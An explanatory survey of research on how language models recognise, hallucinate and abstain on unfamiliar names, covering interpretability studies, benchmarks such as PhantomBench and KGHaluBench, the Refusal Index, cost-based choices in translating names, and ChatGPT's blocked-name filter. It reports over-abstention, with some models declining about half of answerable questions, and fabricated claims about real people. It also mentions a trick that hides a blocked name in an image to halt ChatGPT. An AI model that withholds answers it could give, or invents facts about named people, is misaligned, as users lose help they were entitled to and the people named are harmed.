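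*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, describes a small experiment that repeated part of this work on the base version of Gemma. The experiment added the features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin to a prompt about Batkin. At double strength, the model's probability that he plays basketball rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top prediction, but at five times the strength it fell to 1.6%. Removing all 4,697 of these features from the Jordan prompt did no more damage than removing the same number at random. The experiment used only a handful of prompts and found no compact circuit for recognising a name in this model.

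### Half-familiar names

If recognising a name stops a model from declining to answer, the riskiest names are those it recognises without having the fact it needs. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. Several "known" features were active, though less so than for Michael Jordan, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined. When they asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any suppression.

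In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are by having Llama 3 8B answer 12,293 questions about people and things in Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning that the model had drawn on something it had learned about the name. An example is the claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that texts often mention with him.

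There were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 others. Associated errors made up 1% of answers about the subjects with the least visited Wikipedia pages and 14% of answers about those with the most visited, even though famous names produced fewer errors overall.

Detectors that read the model's internal state mostly failed on associated errors, where the state behind a false answer about Obama, for example, looks much like the state behind a true one. The detectors' AUROC, the probability that they score a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, was 0.86–0.93 on the other errors but only 0.48–0.69 on associated ones. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Training the model to decline had the same weakness, with refusal rates of 82% for the other errors and 33% for associated ones.

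A model can also replace a half-familiar name with a more famous one. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) analyses a prompt that described Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur. The model gave a far higher probability to Elon Musk, who shares his first name and fits most of the description. The paper attributes this to associations reinforced in training, which shift the model's representation towards the more frequent name. A silent substitution, such as Lin Huiyin for Lin Qiaozhi, could happen the same way.

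### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

A signal that something is missing is useful only if it can outweigh the tendency to answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied this competition in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026), which they published in September. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every token a raw score. The researchers separated the tokens that begin phrases such as "Insufficient evidence" from all the others, and calculated:

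margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token

If the margin is positive, the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its top answering token was about 26 times as probable as its top abstaining token (e^3.25 ≈ 26). The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

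The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five model families. Some questions had no definitive answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some required several documents, one of which was missing. The margin was usually lower for these unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models were sensitive to the difference. They still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

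To find the parts of a model responsible for the margin, Nguyen and colleagues gave each component a dial from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). The components were the attention heads and the blocks of ordinary computation between them. A program then set the dials in three steps:

1. It adjusted all the dials together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from those settings, it pushed every dial towards 0. Components that stayed on anyway counted as promoting answers.
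3. Starting from the same settings, it pushed every dial towards 1. Components that stayed off anyway counted as promoting abstention.

Most components followed the pressure to answer. A median of 5.2% resisted it, and these make up the circuit. The components that promote answers tend to be in earlier layers. When a model correctly declined an unanswerable question, the push towards answering built until about 80% of the way through the layers, then reversed. When the model answered instead, the correction came too late or was too weak.

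The researchers also amplified each group. Making the answer-promoting components ten times as strong almost eliminated wrong abstentions, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions when the researchers made the abstention-promoting components a thousand times as strong. The two labels are a simplification, because disabling the answer-promoting components led the models to answer more of the questions they had previously declined. Apparently, these components also help to distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

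Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small network to read the circuit's activity and decide whether the model should answer. This raised the accuracy of the decision from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut wrong abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that read randomly chosen components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%, so the choice of components mattered. But the best existing detector in the comparison, which reads a model's activity more broadly, was close behind, with an average of 79.2%. On two datasets not used in training, the gain over the models' own decisions was 6.9 points.

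All of this concerns unanswerable questions, not unfamiliar names. "Where did Lin Qiaozhi study medicine?" has an answer, even if a model has never learned it, and the study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions. Heindrich and colleagues' results also give some reason to doubt that a detector trained on missing documents would work for unfamiliar people.

### Invented entities in long answers

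A single decision before the first word is not enough for a long answer, which may contain dozens of names. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that gives each token a score while the model is writing. They trained it in three steps:

1. Several models wrote long answers to factual questions, for example about famous people and court cases.
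2. Claude Sonnet 4, with access to web search, picked out the names, dates and citations, and marked whether it could find support for each.
3. The detector, a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the model's last layers, learned to predict these marks. A stronger version also made small adjustments to the model itself.

On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, the stronger version of the detector had an AUROC of 0.90. Semantic entropy, a slower method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored 0.71. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities, the detector caught 72% of unsupported ones.

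The marks contain errors. When the researchers planted false details in passages from Wikipedia, the marking procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. It also counted an entity as invented if the search found too little information to decide. It could therefore have marked the correct name of a private person, such as Zhang Wei, as a hallucination, and the detector may have learned to flag some names merely because they are obscure.

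Obeso and colleagues also used the detector to make a model abstain. On a set of difficult factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered. But reducing errors meaningfully also prevented about half of the correct answers, a tradeoff the researchers consider impractical for real use.

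### Does a model know that it does not know?

Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features they found may be a form of self-knowledge. The evidence supports a modest version of this claim, that the models they tested distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones and that this distinction affects whether they answer. But familiarity with a name is a poor predictor of whether the model's next claim about the person or thing it names will be true.

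*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish language model, on the names of athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Before the model wrote anything, Brzezinka measured how concentrated its internal activity was. This measure separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95–1.00, and famous names from obscure ones about equally well.

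The models hardly ever acted on this signal. In 2,520 answers about athletes, two thirds of which concerned obscure or invented ones, they declined twice and hedged once. The smallest model had an almost perfect familiarity signal, but under strict grading it described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly in all five attempts. The largest did so for 19. Under a more lenient rule that allowed for answers cut short by the length limit, the counts were 6 and 33.

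Asking a model how sure it is may not reveal the signal. *Knowing Without Naming* (November 2026) had 14 models name things from their definitions in English and Chinese. Internal measurements separated failed attempts from successful ones, in two cases before the model had written anything, but the models' stated confidence was no better than chance at doing so. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Asking can work when the contrast is stark, however. In Li and Shi's comparisons, leading models almost never picked an invented entity over one they knew.

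The word "knows" also calls for caution because Obeso and colleagues' detectors worked almost as well on text written by a different model, with the AUROC usually only 0.02–0.04 lower. A detector attached to one model can't measure another model's uncertainty, so much of what it picks up must be how plausible or familiar a name is to the model reading it.

It is fair to say that a model "knows that it does not know" a wholly unfamiliar name, if this means only that the information is present inside the model. The phrase is misleading for a half-familiar name such as Karpathy, because the model has a signal that it recognises the name but no equally reliable signal that it has attributed the wrong paper to him.

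### When the model only has to translate the name

None of the studies reported here tests these signals when a model has to render a name in another language. Ferrando and colleagues' prompts all ask for facts. Some of the work covers languages other than English, but changing the language of a question is different from asking for a name's foreign form. Brzezinka's questions are in Polish, and *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) deals with robustness across languages. The forum experiment on Gemma used both English and Arabic, and in Arabic the model's top prediction for the Eiffel Tower's city was Dubai. But its Arabic prompt turned Michael Batkin into محمد باتكين (Muhammad Batkin), so the two prompts did not test the same name.

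There are good reasons to expect that the signals would be less useful for translation:

- A model may have a strong "unknown" signal for 林巧稚 and still romanise the name correctly, so declining would be a mistake.
- The "known" signal should be strong for *The Catcher in the Rye* whether or not the model has learned the Italian title.
- If a model replaces Lin Qiaozhi with Lin Huiyin, a detector of invented entities has little reason to object, because the architect was a real and well-documented person. It might even be more likely to flag the correct name. Obeso and colleagues say that their method does not target text that contradicts a supplied source, which is exactly what a wrong name in a translation does.

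Translation needs a signal for whether the model has the right form of the name. The closest study is *Knowing Without Naming*, whose models had to produce a form rather than a fact about it. Among failures where the test clearly showed whether the model recognised the answer it couldn't produce, cases of recognition outnumbered cases of non-recognition by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese. Researchers could look for a similar signal in translation by recording a model's internal activity just before it writes each title in XC-Translate and checking whether this activity predicts which titles it gets wrong.

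## Abstention, its forms and its costs

A model that can't be sure of a name can abstain in several ways, and some of them still give the reader a usable translation. Suppose a Chinese article about the obstetrician 林巧稚 misprints her name as 林巧雅, which is Lin Qiaoya in pinyin. A model translating the sentence about the babies she delivered could respond in any of these ways:

| Form of abstention | Possible response | Does the translation go ahead? |
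|---|---|---|
| Refusing | "I can't translate this sentence." | No |
| Stating uncertainty | "Lin Qiaoya (name uncertain) delivered…" | Yes, if the model also gives a rendering |
| Asking | "Is the name 林巧雅 correct?" | Only once the user replies |
| Offering a likely alternative | "Lin Qiaoya [possibly Lin Qiaozhi] delivered…" | Yes |
| Leaving the name in the source script with a note | "林巧雅 [name not confirmed] delivered…" | Yes |

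A model that refuses to translate a sentence because of one unfamiliar name also withholds the rest, which it could have translated. Asking the user works well in a chat, but for subtitles or a batch of a thousand documents the model also needs to supply a provisional translation. It can safely offer an alternative name only if it keeps the printed name next to it. If it writes just "Lin Qiaozhi", it has silently replaced the printed name, even if the replacement is right. Notes also need to be clearly recognizable as notes, because American officials and computers have treated FNU, the marker for a missing first name, as the name itself.

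Nearly all the research on abstention is about factual questions, where "I don't know who this is" can be a complete answer, so its results apply only partly to translation.

Models also abstain for different reasons, which *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) separates into ambiguous questions, limits of knowledge and safety. To study limits of knowledge, it replaces the name of a real person, place or work in a question with a fictional name of the same type and changes nothing else. If the model answers one version and declines the other, the name must be the reason.

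### How PhantomBench invents names

The largest test of this kind is *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which asks models about 62,411 things that don't exist. A model can't be right about any of them, so the researchers count every answer that treats one as real, without enough caution, as a hallucination. They made the list in three steps:

1. **Recombining real names.** A program looked for phrases that recur in the names of real events, works and places, such as "Battle for", and attached rarer words from names in the same category. One result was "Battle for Wagner". For technical terms, it replaced half the words of a real term, sometimes with a blend of two other words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", from "enteric" and "macromolecule".
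2. **Removing anything that exists.** This produced 109,573 candidates. The researchers searched for each one, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They discarded the 31,001 that appeared even once.
3. **Limiting repetition.** They then thinned out the names so that no phrase such as "Battle for" appeared in more than 20 of them.

The final list has 36,901 terms and 25,510 names. The names include "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

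A name that is missing from Dolma could still exist, so Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash check a sample of 2,260 with Google Search. It flagged 4.6% as real, and excluding these barely changed the results. Two fluent English speakers also rated a sample and found the invented names about as plausible as rare real ones, but less specific (2.6 against 3.6 on a five-point scale). "Delta Air train crash", for example, could be read as a loose description of a real accident, which makes trying to answer slightly more excusable.

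### Asking whether something exists and asking what it is

Each model got four kinds of question about each item: whether it exists, what it means or refers to, when it happened or began, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer was an abstention. On 120 test answers, it agreed with four human annotators at least as well as they agreed with one another.

Jung and Gonen tested six small, widely downloaded models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on the full list. When asked whether a thing existed, the models wrongly said it did 16.2% of the time on average. When asked what it was, they described it as real 33.4% of the time. Jung and Gonen attribute the difference to the wording, because "What is the Dock Hill miners' strike?" already assumes there was a strike, and models tend to go along with the assumption.

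Gemma 3 12B accounts for much of both averages. It hallucinated on 73.3% of all questions and on 86.7% of those about meaning. Without it, the averages fall to about 10% for existence and 23% for meaning, but the gap remains.

The assumption in the question can't be the whole explanation either. "When did the Dock Hill miners' strike take place?" also assumes that the strike happened, yet Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated on only 1.4% of questions about dates, compared with 10.0% of those about existence. Jung and Gonen suggest that the kind of answer matters too, because a date or a place has to be specific, while a model can answer a question about meaning with almost anything plausible. They also found high hallucination rates for other open questions, such as those about a term's main advantages.

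An application could try to use the gap by first asking the model whether a thing exists, then asking the user's question only if the answer is yes. Jung and Gonen did not test this, and it would not help with names the model wrongly accepts at the first step.

### Newer, larger and reasoning models

The researchers tested 23 models in all, most of them on smaller samples. These are some of the hallucination rates on 1,200 invented names:

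| Model | Does it exist? | What is it? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 24% | 16% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8% | 24% | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 5% | 62% | 56% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9% | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9% | 31% | 14% | 28% |

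Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, described an invented name as real in 31% of answers about what the name referred to, and an invented technical term as real in 42%. It did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash but worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on all four questions about names, sometimes only slightly, so newer versions do not always do better. Google's Flash models are built for speed and low cost, and the study has no comparable figures for the strongest models of late 2026.

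Larger models didn't reliably hallucinate less. In the Qwen 3 family, hallucination mostly fell as models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, then rose sharply at 32 billion. Llama's 70-billion-parameter model invented a location for 36% of the names, nine or ten times the rate of the 8-billion-parameter model. Part of that difference may come from training, since the two models are from different releases (3.1 and 3.3).

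Models that reason before answering did badly on every type of question except whether a name existed. GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, rejected 95% of the invented names when asked whether they existed, yet gave a location for 80% of them. The rate for locations fell to 68% at the medium reasoning setting, which suggests that more reasoning helped. However, the model ran out of space on about half of the location questions at that setting, and the rate covers only the answers it finished. The comparison is misleading if the unfinished questions tended to involve harder or easier names. *HalluHard* (2026), another hallucination benchmark, found that the effect of reasoning on abstention depends on the model.

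Training models for a specific field also had mixed effects. On invented medical terms, MedGemma hallucinated about half as often as the general model Gemma 3 4B (47% against 90%). On invented legal terms, the legal model SaulLM hallucinated much more often than the general model Mistral 7B (90% against 64%). A lawyer who picks SaulLM for its expertise may more often get confident explanations of terms that don't exist.

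### Do invented names behave like rare ones?

Few users ask about events that never happened, so PhantomBench is mainly useful if models treat invented names as they treat rare real ones. Jung and Gonen tested eight models on invented items, rare items that appear at most 15 times in Dolma, and common items that appear at least 500 times. Each model answered four kinds of question about separate sets of terms and names, which gave 64 pairs of abstention rates for each comparison between two groups.

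Abstention rates for invented items had a correlation of 0.777 with those for rare items, but only 0.306 with those for common items. A model that often declines questions about invented festivals is therefore likely to decline questions about obscure real ones, but its abstention rate on invented festivals is a weaker guide to whether it will decline questions about famous ones.

Models also abstained from invented and rare items in similar ways. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstentions into five kinds, which partly match the forms in the table above:

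- The model admits that it doesn't know the thing or can't confirm that it exists.
- It suggests a similar name, on the assumption that the user made a mistake.
- It asks for more context.
- It takes the name apart and makes a cautious guess from the pieces.
- It accepts that the thing exists but declines to give the detail, for example by replying that a concept has no particular date.

The researchers compared each pair of groups by calculating the share of abstentions that would have to change category for the two to match. The median share was 9% between invented and rare items, but over 40% between either of those groups and common items. The models more often treated common items as real and withheld only the detail.

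Abstention rates on invented and rare names can be highly correlated across models and still differ. A model could abstain on 90% of invented names and 50% of rare ones, and the correlation would still be high if other models had a similar gap. *HalluHard* suggests that this gap exists. In its questions about artworks and research papers, models were more likely to abstain when the item was made up than when it was real but obscure. Invented names are therefore useful for ranking models, but they probably make models look safer than they are with a little-known novelist or a village festival.

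Models hallucinated slightly more on invented items that looked more natural or more like real ones, with correlations of about 0.2. This fits the earlier finding that half-familiar names are risky.

Abstaining on a question about a rare but real item can also be a mistake, because the model might have answered correctly. PhantomBench can't measure this loss. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, which did best on invented items, also declined relatively many questions about existing ones. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that part of these models' success may come from a general tendency to decline.

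### False claims inside an abstention

A response can include an admission of ignorance about a name and still mislead the reader. When asked where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, Mistral 7B first replied that the incident was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on 1 November 2017, including details that the researchers mark as hallucinated.

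Jung and Gonen read 64 abstentions closely. In 23 of them, the model made specific claims about something related, and in 11 (17.2% of the 64) at least one claim was false or concerned something that doesn't exist. With so few answers, the true rate of such errors could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 28%. Offering an alternative is one of the most helpful forms of abstention, but this finding suggests that it can also introduce errors. A model can ask "Did you mean Lin Qiaozhi?", which is easy to check, but it should not add biographical details it is unsure of.

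Web search removes some of these errors. Jung and Gonen noticed that the current chat versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude often search before they answer, and that this helps them abstain from invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. They give three reasons why search is not a full solution:

- A rare name may return a few pages, which is enough to encourage an answer but not enough to make it correct.
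- In languages other than English, a search may find too little about things that do exist, so the model abstains when it should answer.
- Some users can't let a model search, for reasons of privacy, security or cost. Hospitals and national security agencies are examples, and mistakes there can be especially harmful.

### How far PhantomBench covers people

PhantomBench contains almost nothing about people. More than half of its list consists of technical terms, which aren't proper names. One of its sources is PopQA, a set of questions about little-known subjects, from which the researchers removed names they expected to belong to people, to avoid privacy problems. Only 441 of the invented names are based on the remaining PopQA names, and these resemble the names of works and places. The other proper names are modelled on events, such as festivals, elections, accidents and battles.

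The rates could be higher or lower for people. The name "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival" includes the city, the type of event and what it shows, so a model can produce a plausible description from the name alone. "Zhang Wei" contains very little information, but thousands of real people share the name, and a model can borrow from their biographies. The other evidence on invented people is mixed. The Polish model Bielik almost never declined questions about invented athletes, but few answers about invented people passed Li and Shi's recognition test, which invited models to answer "unknown".

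### The cost of declining too often

A model that declines every question gets a perfect score on a benchmark of invented names, so researchers need questions that have answers to measure the drawbacks of abstention. For *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) drew people, businesses, paintings and other subjects at random from Wikidata and asked 25 models for a 200-word overview of each that included three particular facts. For the actor Robin Williams, these might be his occupation, place of birth and children. The question also gave his dates so that the model wouldn't describe a namesake.

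A program classified each response as an abstention, as "aligned" (broadly matching the subject's description) or as a hallucination about something else. It then checked the three facts in the aligned responses. Its classifications agreed with human judgment 79% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

Two small models show how much abstention can help:

| Model | Aligned | Abstained | Hallucinated |
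|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.80% | 31.20% | 30.00% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.80% | 2.53% | 58.67% |

Llama and Gemma described the right subject equally often. When Llama didn't, it declined to answer about half the time, while Gemma nearly always made something up. A Llama user would therefore get about half as many false overviews as a Gemma user.

Robertson and colleagues infer from the equal shares of aligned responses that the models have equally broad knowledge. But Llama may have been able to answer correctly about some of the subjects it declined to discuss. Its knowledge would then be broader than Gemma's, and some of its abstentions would be over-abstention, the withholding of correct answers. The benchmark can't show whether this happened, because nobody made Llama answer the questions it had declined.

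Over-abstention is a more obvious worry for models that decline about half of all questions, such as GPT-OSS 20B (55.9%), GPT-5 mini (49.7%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49.4%). The full GPT-5 declined only 10.1%, and 8.2% of its answers were about the wrong thing, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5 mini. In overviews about the right thing, GPT-5 mini got wrong or left out 28% of the requested facts, compared with 24% for GPT-5. GPT-5 mini's users therefore received far fewer overviews, and those were no more reliable overall. The larger model probably knows more, so the comparison doesn't prove that the smaller one was wrong to decline, but someone who asks the smaller model about an obscure painter still gets no information about half the time.

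The benchmark's scoring also affects which model looks best. A response earns up to three points for correct facts, one for abstaining and none for a hallucination. A model that declined every question would score about 33%, before an adjustment for difficulty, and would beat six of the 25 models. A developer who considers abstentions worthless would give them no points and get a different ranking.

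Declining a whole question is also crude, because models often recognise the subject but get a detail wrong. In about 40% of responses from the stronger models, exactly one of the three facts was wrong or missing. The ideal response would state the two facts the model has good grounds for and admit that it doesn't have the third. KGHaluBench scores a missing fact the same as a false one, so it doesn't reward this.

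Robertson and colleagues recommend "constructive abstention", in which the model also tells the user where to find reliable information. It could suggest the distributor's website in the target country for the name of a foreign film, or a library catalogue for Lin Qiaozhi's preferred spelling. The user still has to do some work, but far less than after a bare "I don't know".

### Does a model refuse the right questions?

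A model can decline half of all questions and choose them well, or choose them more or less at random. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, proposed a score for this, the Refusal Index. For each question, let r be the probability that the model refuses and w the probability that its answer would be wrong. Then:

Refusal Index = correlation between the ranking of questions by r and their ranking by w

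An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and an index of 0 means that its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

Researchers normally see one response to each question, not the probabilities, so Pan and colleagues estimate the index in three steps:

1. Ask all the questions and allow the model to refuse.
2. Ask the refused questions again, with instructions to always answer, and check whether the answers are right.
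3. Count the questions in each of the four combinations of refused or answered and right or wrong, then calculate which correlation best explains the counts. This step assumes that the tendencies to refuse and to be wrong are linked in the same way as two variables that follow a joint bell curve. If the curve's own correlation is ρ, the index is (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

Take two imaginary models that each refuse 400 of 1,000 questions. If forced to answer everything, each would get 400 right.

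| | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Refused, would be right | Refused, would be wrong | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 360 | 240 | 40 | 360 | about 0.74 |
| Model B | 240 | 360 | 160 | 240 | 0 |

By refusing to answer, Model A loses 40 correct answers and avoids 360 wrong ones. Model B loses 160 and avoids 240, which is no better than refusing at random. Their refusal rates are identical, so the rate alone can't distinguish them. KGHaluBench would need the second round of questions to show whether Llama's abstentions were justified.

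Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mainly on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also varied the instructions, from answering if confident to preferring "unanswered" over any risk of error. In the five models for which they detail this comparison, the refusal rate varied about four times as much as the index, each relative to its own average. The more cautious models were right more often when they answered, but they gave fewer correct answers overall.

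Developers often add an instruction such as "If you are not sure, say that you don't know." These results suggest that the instruction mostly makes a model refuse more often, without making it better at choosing what to refuse. Gemma 3 12B was a partial exception, as its index varied more than those of the other models.

The company that made a model predicted its score on the index better than size or accuracy did, both of which were weak predictors. Accuracy on SimpleQA explained only about a quarter of the differences between models. The two Claude models had the highest scores. Most Qwen models scored higher than their accuracy would suggest, and the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM models scored lower. Pan and colleagues think training methods and data matter more than scale.

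Claude Sonnet 4, which appears in both studies, had one of the best scores for choosing what to refuse, yet it declined 49.4% of KGHaluBench's questions. The two tests use different questions, so the comparison is loose, but the results are compatible because a model can rank questions by difficulty very well and still start refusing at too low a difficulty. This is easier to correct than poor ranking, since instructions can change how much a model refuses.

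The index needs a large set of questions to give stable results, and its rankings of models on different tests agreed only moderately (0.47, where 1 is full agreement and random rankings would score 0.25). Rankings by plain accuracy scored 0.87. The index also needs questions with known answers, so it can't score refusals about invented names by themselves. Pan and colleagues do not claim that it works outside factual questions. A version for translation would have to compare the names a model marks as uncertain with the names it renders wrongly, including titles with several acceptable forms.

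### Blocking a name altogether

A blunt way to stop a model from making false claims about someone is to prevent it from writing the person's name. In late November 2024, Reddit users noticed that whenever ChatGPT was about to write "David Mayer", it stopped, deleted what it had written and displayed "I'm unable to produce a response." 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer* reports that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect anywhere in a conversation. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left didn't bypass the block.

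Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists three more blocked names: Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza. It attributes the blocking to a fixed filter that checks the model's output before the user receives it. Developers who used OpenAI's models directly had no trouble with the names, so the models themselves could still write them.

The filter probably began with Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had generated false statements that he went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the misconduct. He threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. ChatGPT had also generated a false story about a sexual harassment scandal involving Turley, with a citation to a newspaper article that never existed.

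Zittrain had made no complaint, so he asked OpenAI why his name was on the list. His essay in the Berkman Klein Center's *2024-2025 Update* (2025) gives the company's explanation. OpenAI blocked a very small number of names, either because of privacy requests or because ChatGPT kept making things up about the person. Around 2023, someone at OpenAI had checked what ChatGPT wrote about a few professors, and its fabrications about Zittrain were apparently bad enough to put him on the list. The filter was a patch from early 2023 that had barely changed, and OpenAI told him it planned to build something more refined.

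Because the filter stopped every response containing "Jonathan Turley", it stopped every false accusation that used his full name, whereas instructions to a model may fail when a user rephrases the question. But it also stopped true statements that named him in full, and it blocked tasks that required no information about him. For example, ChatGPT could not have translated a news report containing his full name, even though the name is spelled the same in English and French.

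The filter also affected everyone who shared a blocked name, because it matched the letters and not the person. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list because one pupil was called David Mayer. Blocking a more common name, such as "Zhang Wei", would affect far more people. In The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024), Reuben Binns, a professor of human-centred computing at Oxford, described the general problem as finding ways to make shared names unique. Official agencies had already mistaken one David Mayer, a historian who died in 2023, for a Chechen terrorist who had used the name as an alias.

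People can also use a blocked name for sabotage. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the image. Ars Technica pointed out that a website owner might keep ChatGPT from processing a page by adding a blocked name to the text.

OpenAI first suggested that privacy might explain such gaps, then said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and removed the block. The other five names stayed blocked at the time. According to Entrepreneur, ChatGPT then began answering questions about David Mayer by saying that the name was fairly common and asking which person the user meant. The teacher with the class list could have the list sorted without answering that question.

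## Choosing by confidence and cost

Asking which David Mayer a user means takes a few seconds of the user's time, while a false claim about a named person can damage their reputation for years. A model that estimates its own chance of error well could weigh such consequences when choosing whether to ask, transliterate, use a name it recalls, or decline.

### Calibration, coverage and selective risk

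A model's confidence in an answer is the probability it assigns to that answer being correct. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a well-calibrated model renders 100 names with 80% confidence each, about 80 of the renderings are correct.

To be useful, a model's confidence has to be well calibrated, but it also has to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that renders 60% of names correctly and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but an editor can't use its confidence to decide which names to check.

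Two other measures describe what happens when a model answers only above some level of confidence:

coverage = answers given / all questions

selective risk = wrong answers given / answers given

Suppose a model translating 200 film titles uses a title it recalls for 120 of them and gets 12 of those wrong. Its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 10%. For the other 80 films, it can keep the original title. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too, so the two figures need to be read together.

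In translation, the confidence has to concern the form of the name, not how familiar the model is with its bearer.

### The option with the lowest expected cost

Suppose a model is translating a Chinese article into English and comes to an actor's name. English readers know some Chinese actors by a different name, as they know 成龙 (Cheng Long) as Jackie Chan. The model recalls an English name for this actor with confidence p. The following costs are made up for illustration:

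- The right English name costs 0.
- A wrong English name costs 20, because readers will think of somebody else.
- A plain transliteration costs 1, because some readers won't recognise the actor.

The expected cost of an option is the sum, over everything that could happen, of probability times cost. For the recalled name this is p × 0 + (1 − p) × 20. It is lower than the transliteration's cost of 1 only if p is above 0.95. In general, the recalled name is the better choice when

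p > 1 − (cost of the fallback / cost of a wrong name)

A wrong name might cost only 2 in a casual chat about films, where the user would soon notice and correct it. The threshold then falls to 1 − 1/2, or 50%. It depends only on the ratio of the costs, so doubling both doesn't change it.

A model can also reduce the cost of an error. Say that printing 成龙 in brackets after the English name adds 0.5 in clutter, but cuts the cost of a wrong name from 20 to 5 because a reader can check it. The expected costs are then:

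| Confidence in the recalled name | Recalled name alone | Recalled name with the original in brackets | Transliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 93% | 1.40 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Transliteration is cheapest below 90%, the recalled name alone above about 97%, and the version with brackets in between.

On a passport form, transliteration is no longer a safe fallback, because the official spelling may differ from the one a rule produces, as it did for Christos Konstantinidis. If there is a 40% chance that it differs, and a wrong spelling costs 20, transliteration has an expected cost of 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9. Asking the applicant might cost 3, so the model should ask unless it is more than 85% confident (1 − 3/20) in a spelling it recalls.

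### Facts seen once in training

Models don't come out of training with a rule like this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces this to two causes, one in the first stage of training and one in how developers test models afterwards. A revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in April.

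In the first stage, a base model learns to continue text. Its errors on birthdays have a floor, which comes from the following argument:

1. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can get one right reliably only if it was in the training text.
2. Some birthdays are missing from the text. An estimate devised by Alan Turing gives their weight. The share of examples whose fact occurs exactly once is roughly the chance that the next question concerns a fact that has not occurred at all.
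3. The model imitates text in which people usually give a date. For a missing birthday it therefore tends to produce a date too, and nearly every possible date is wrong.

If 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full statement, which holds with at least 99% probability in a simplified setting, is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

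Here s is the share of the N training examples whose fact occurs once, E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays, E is 364. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the floor is about 18%.

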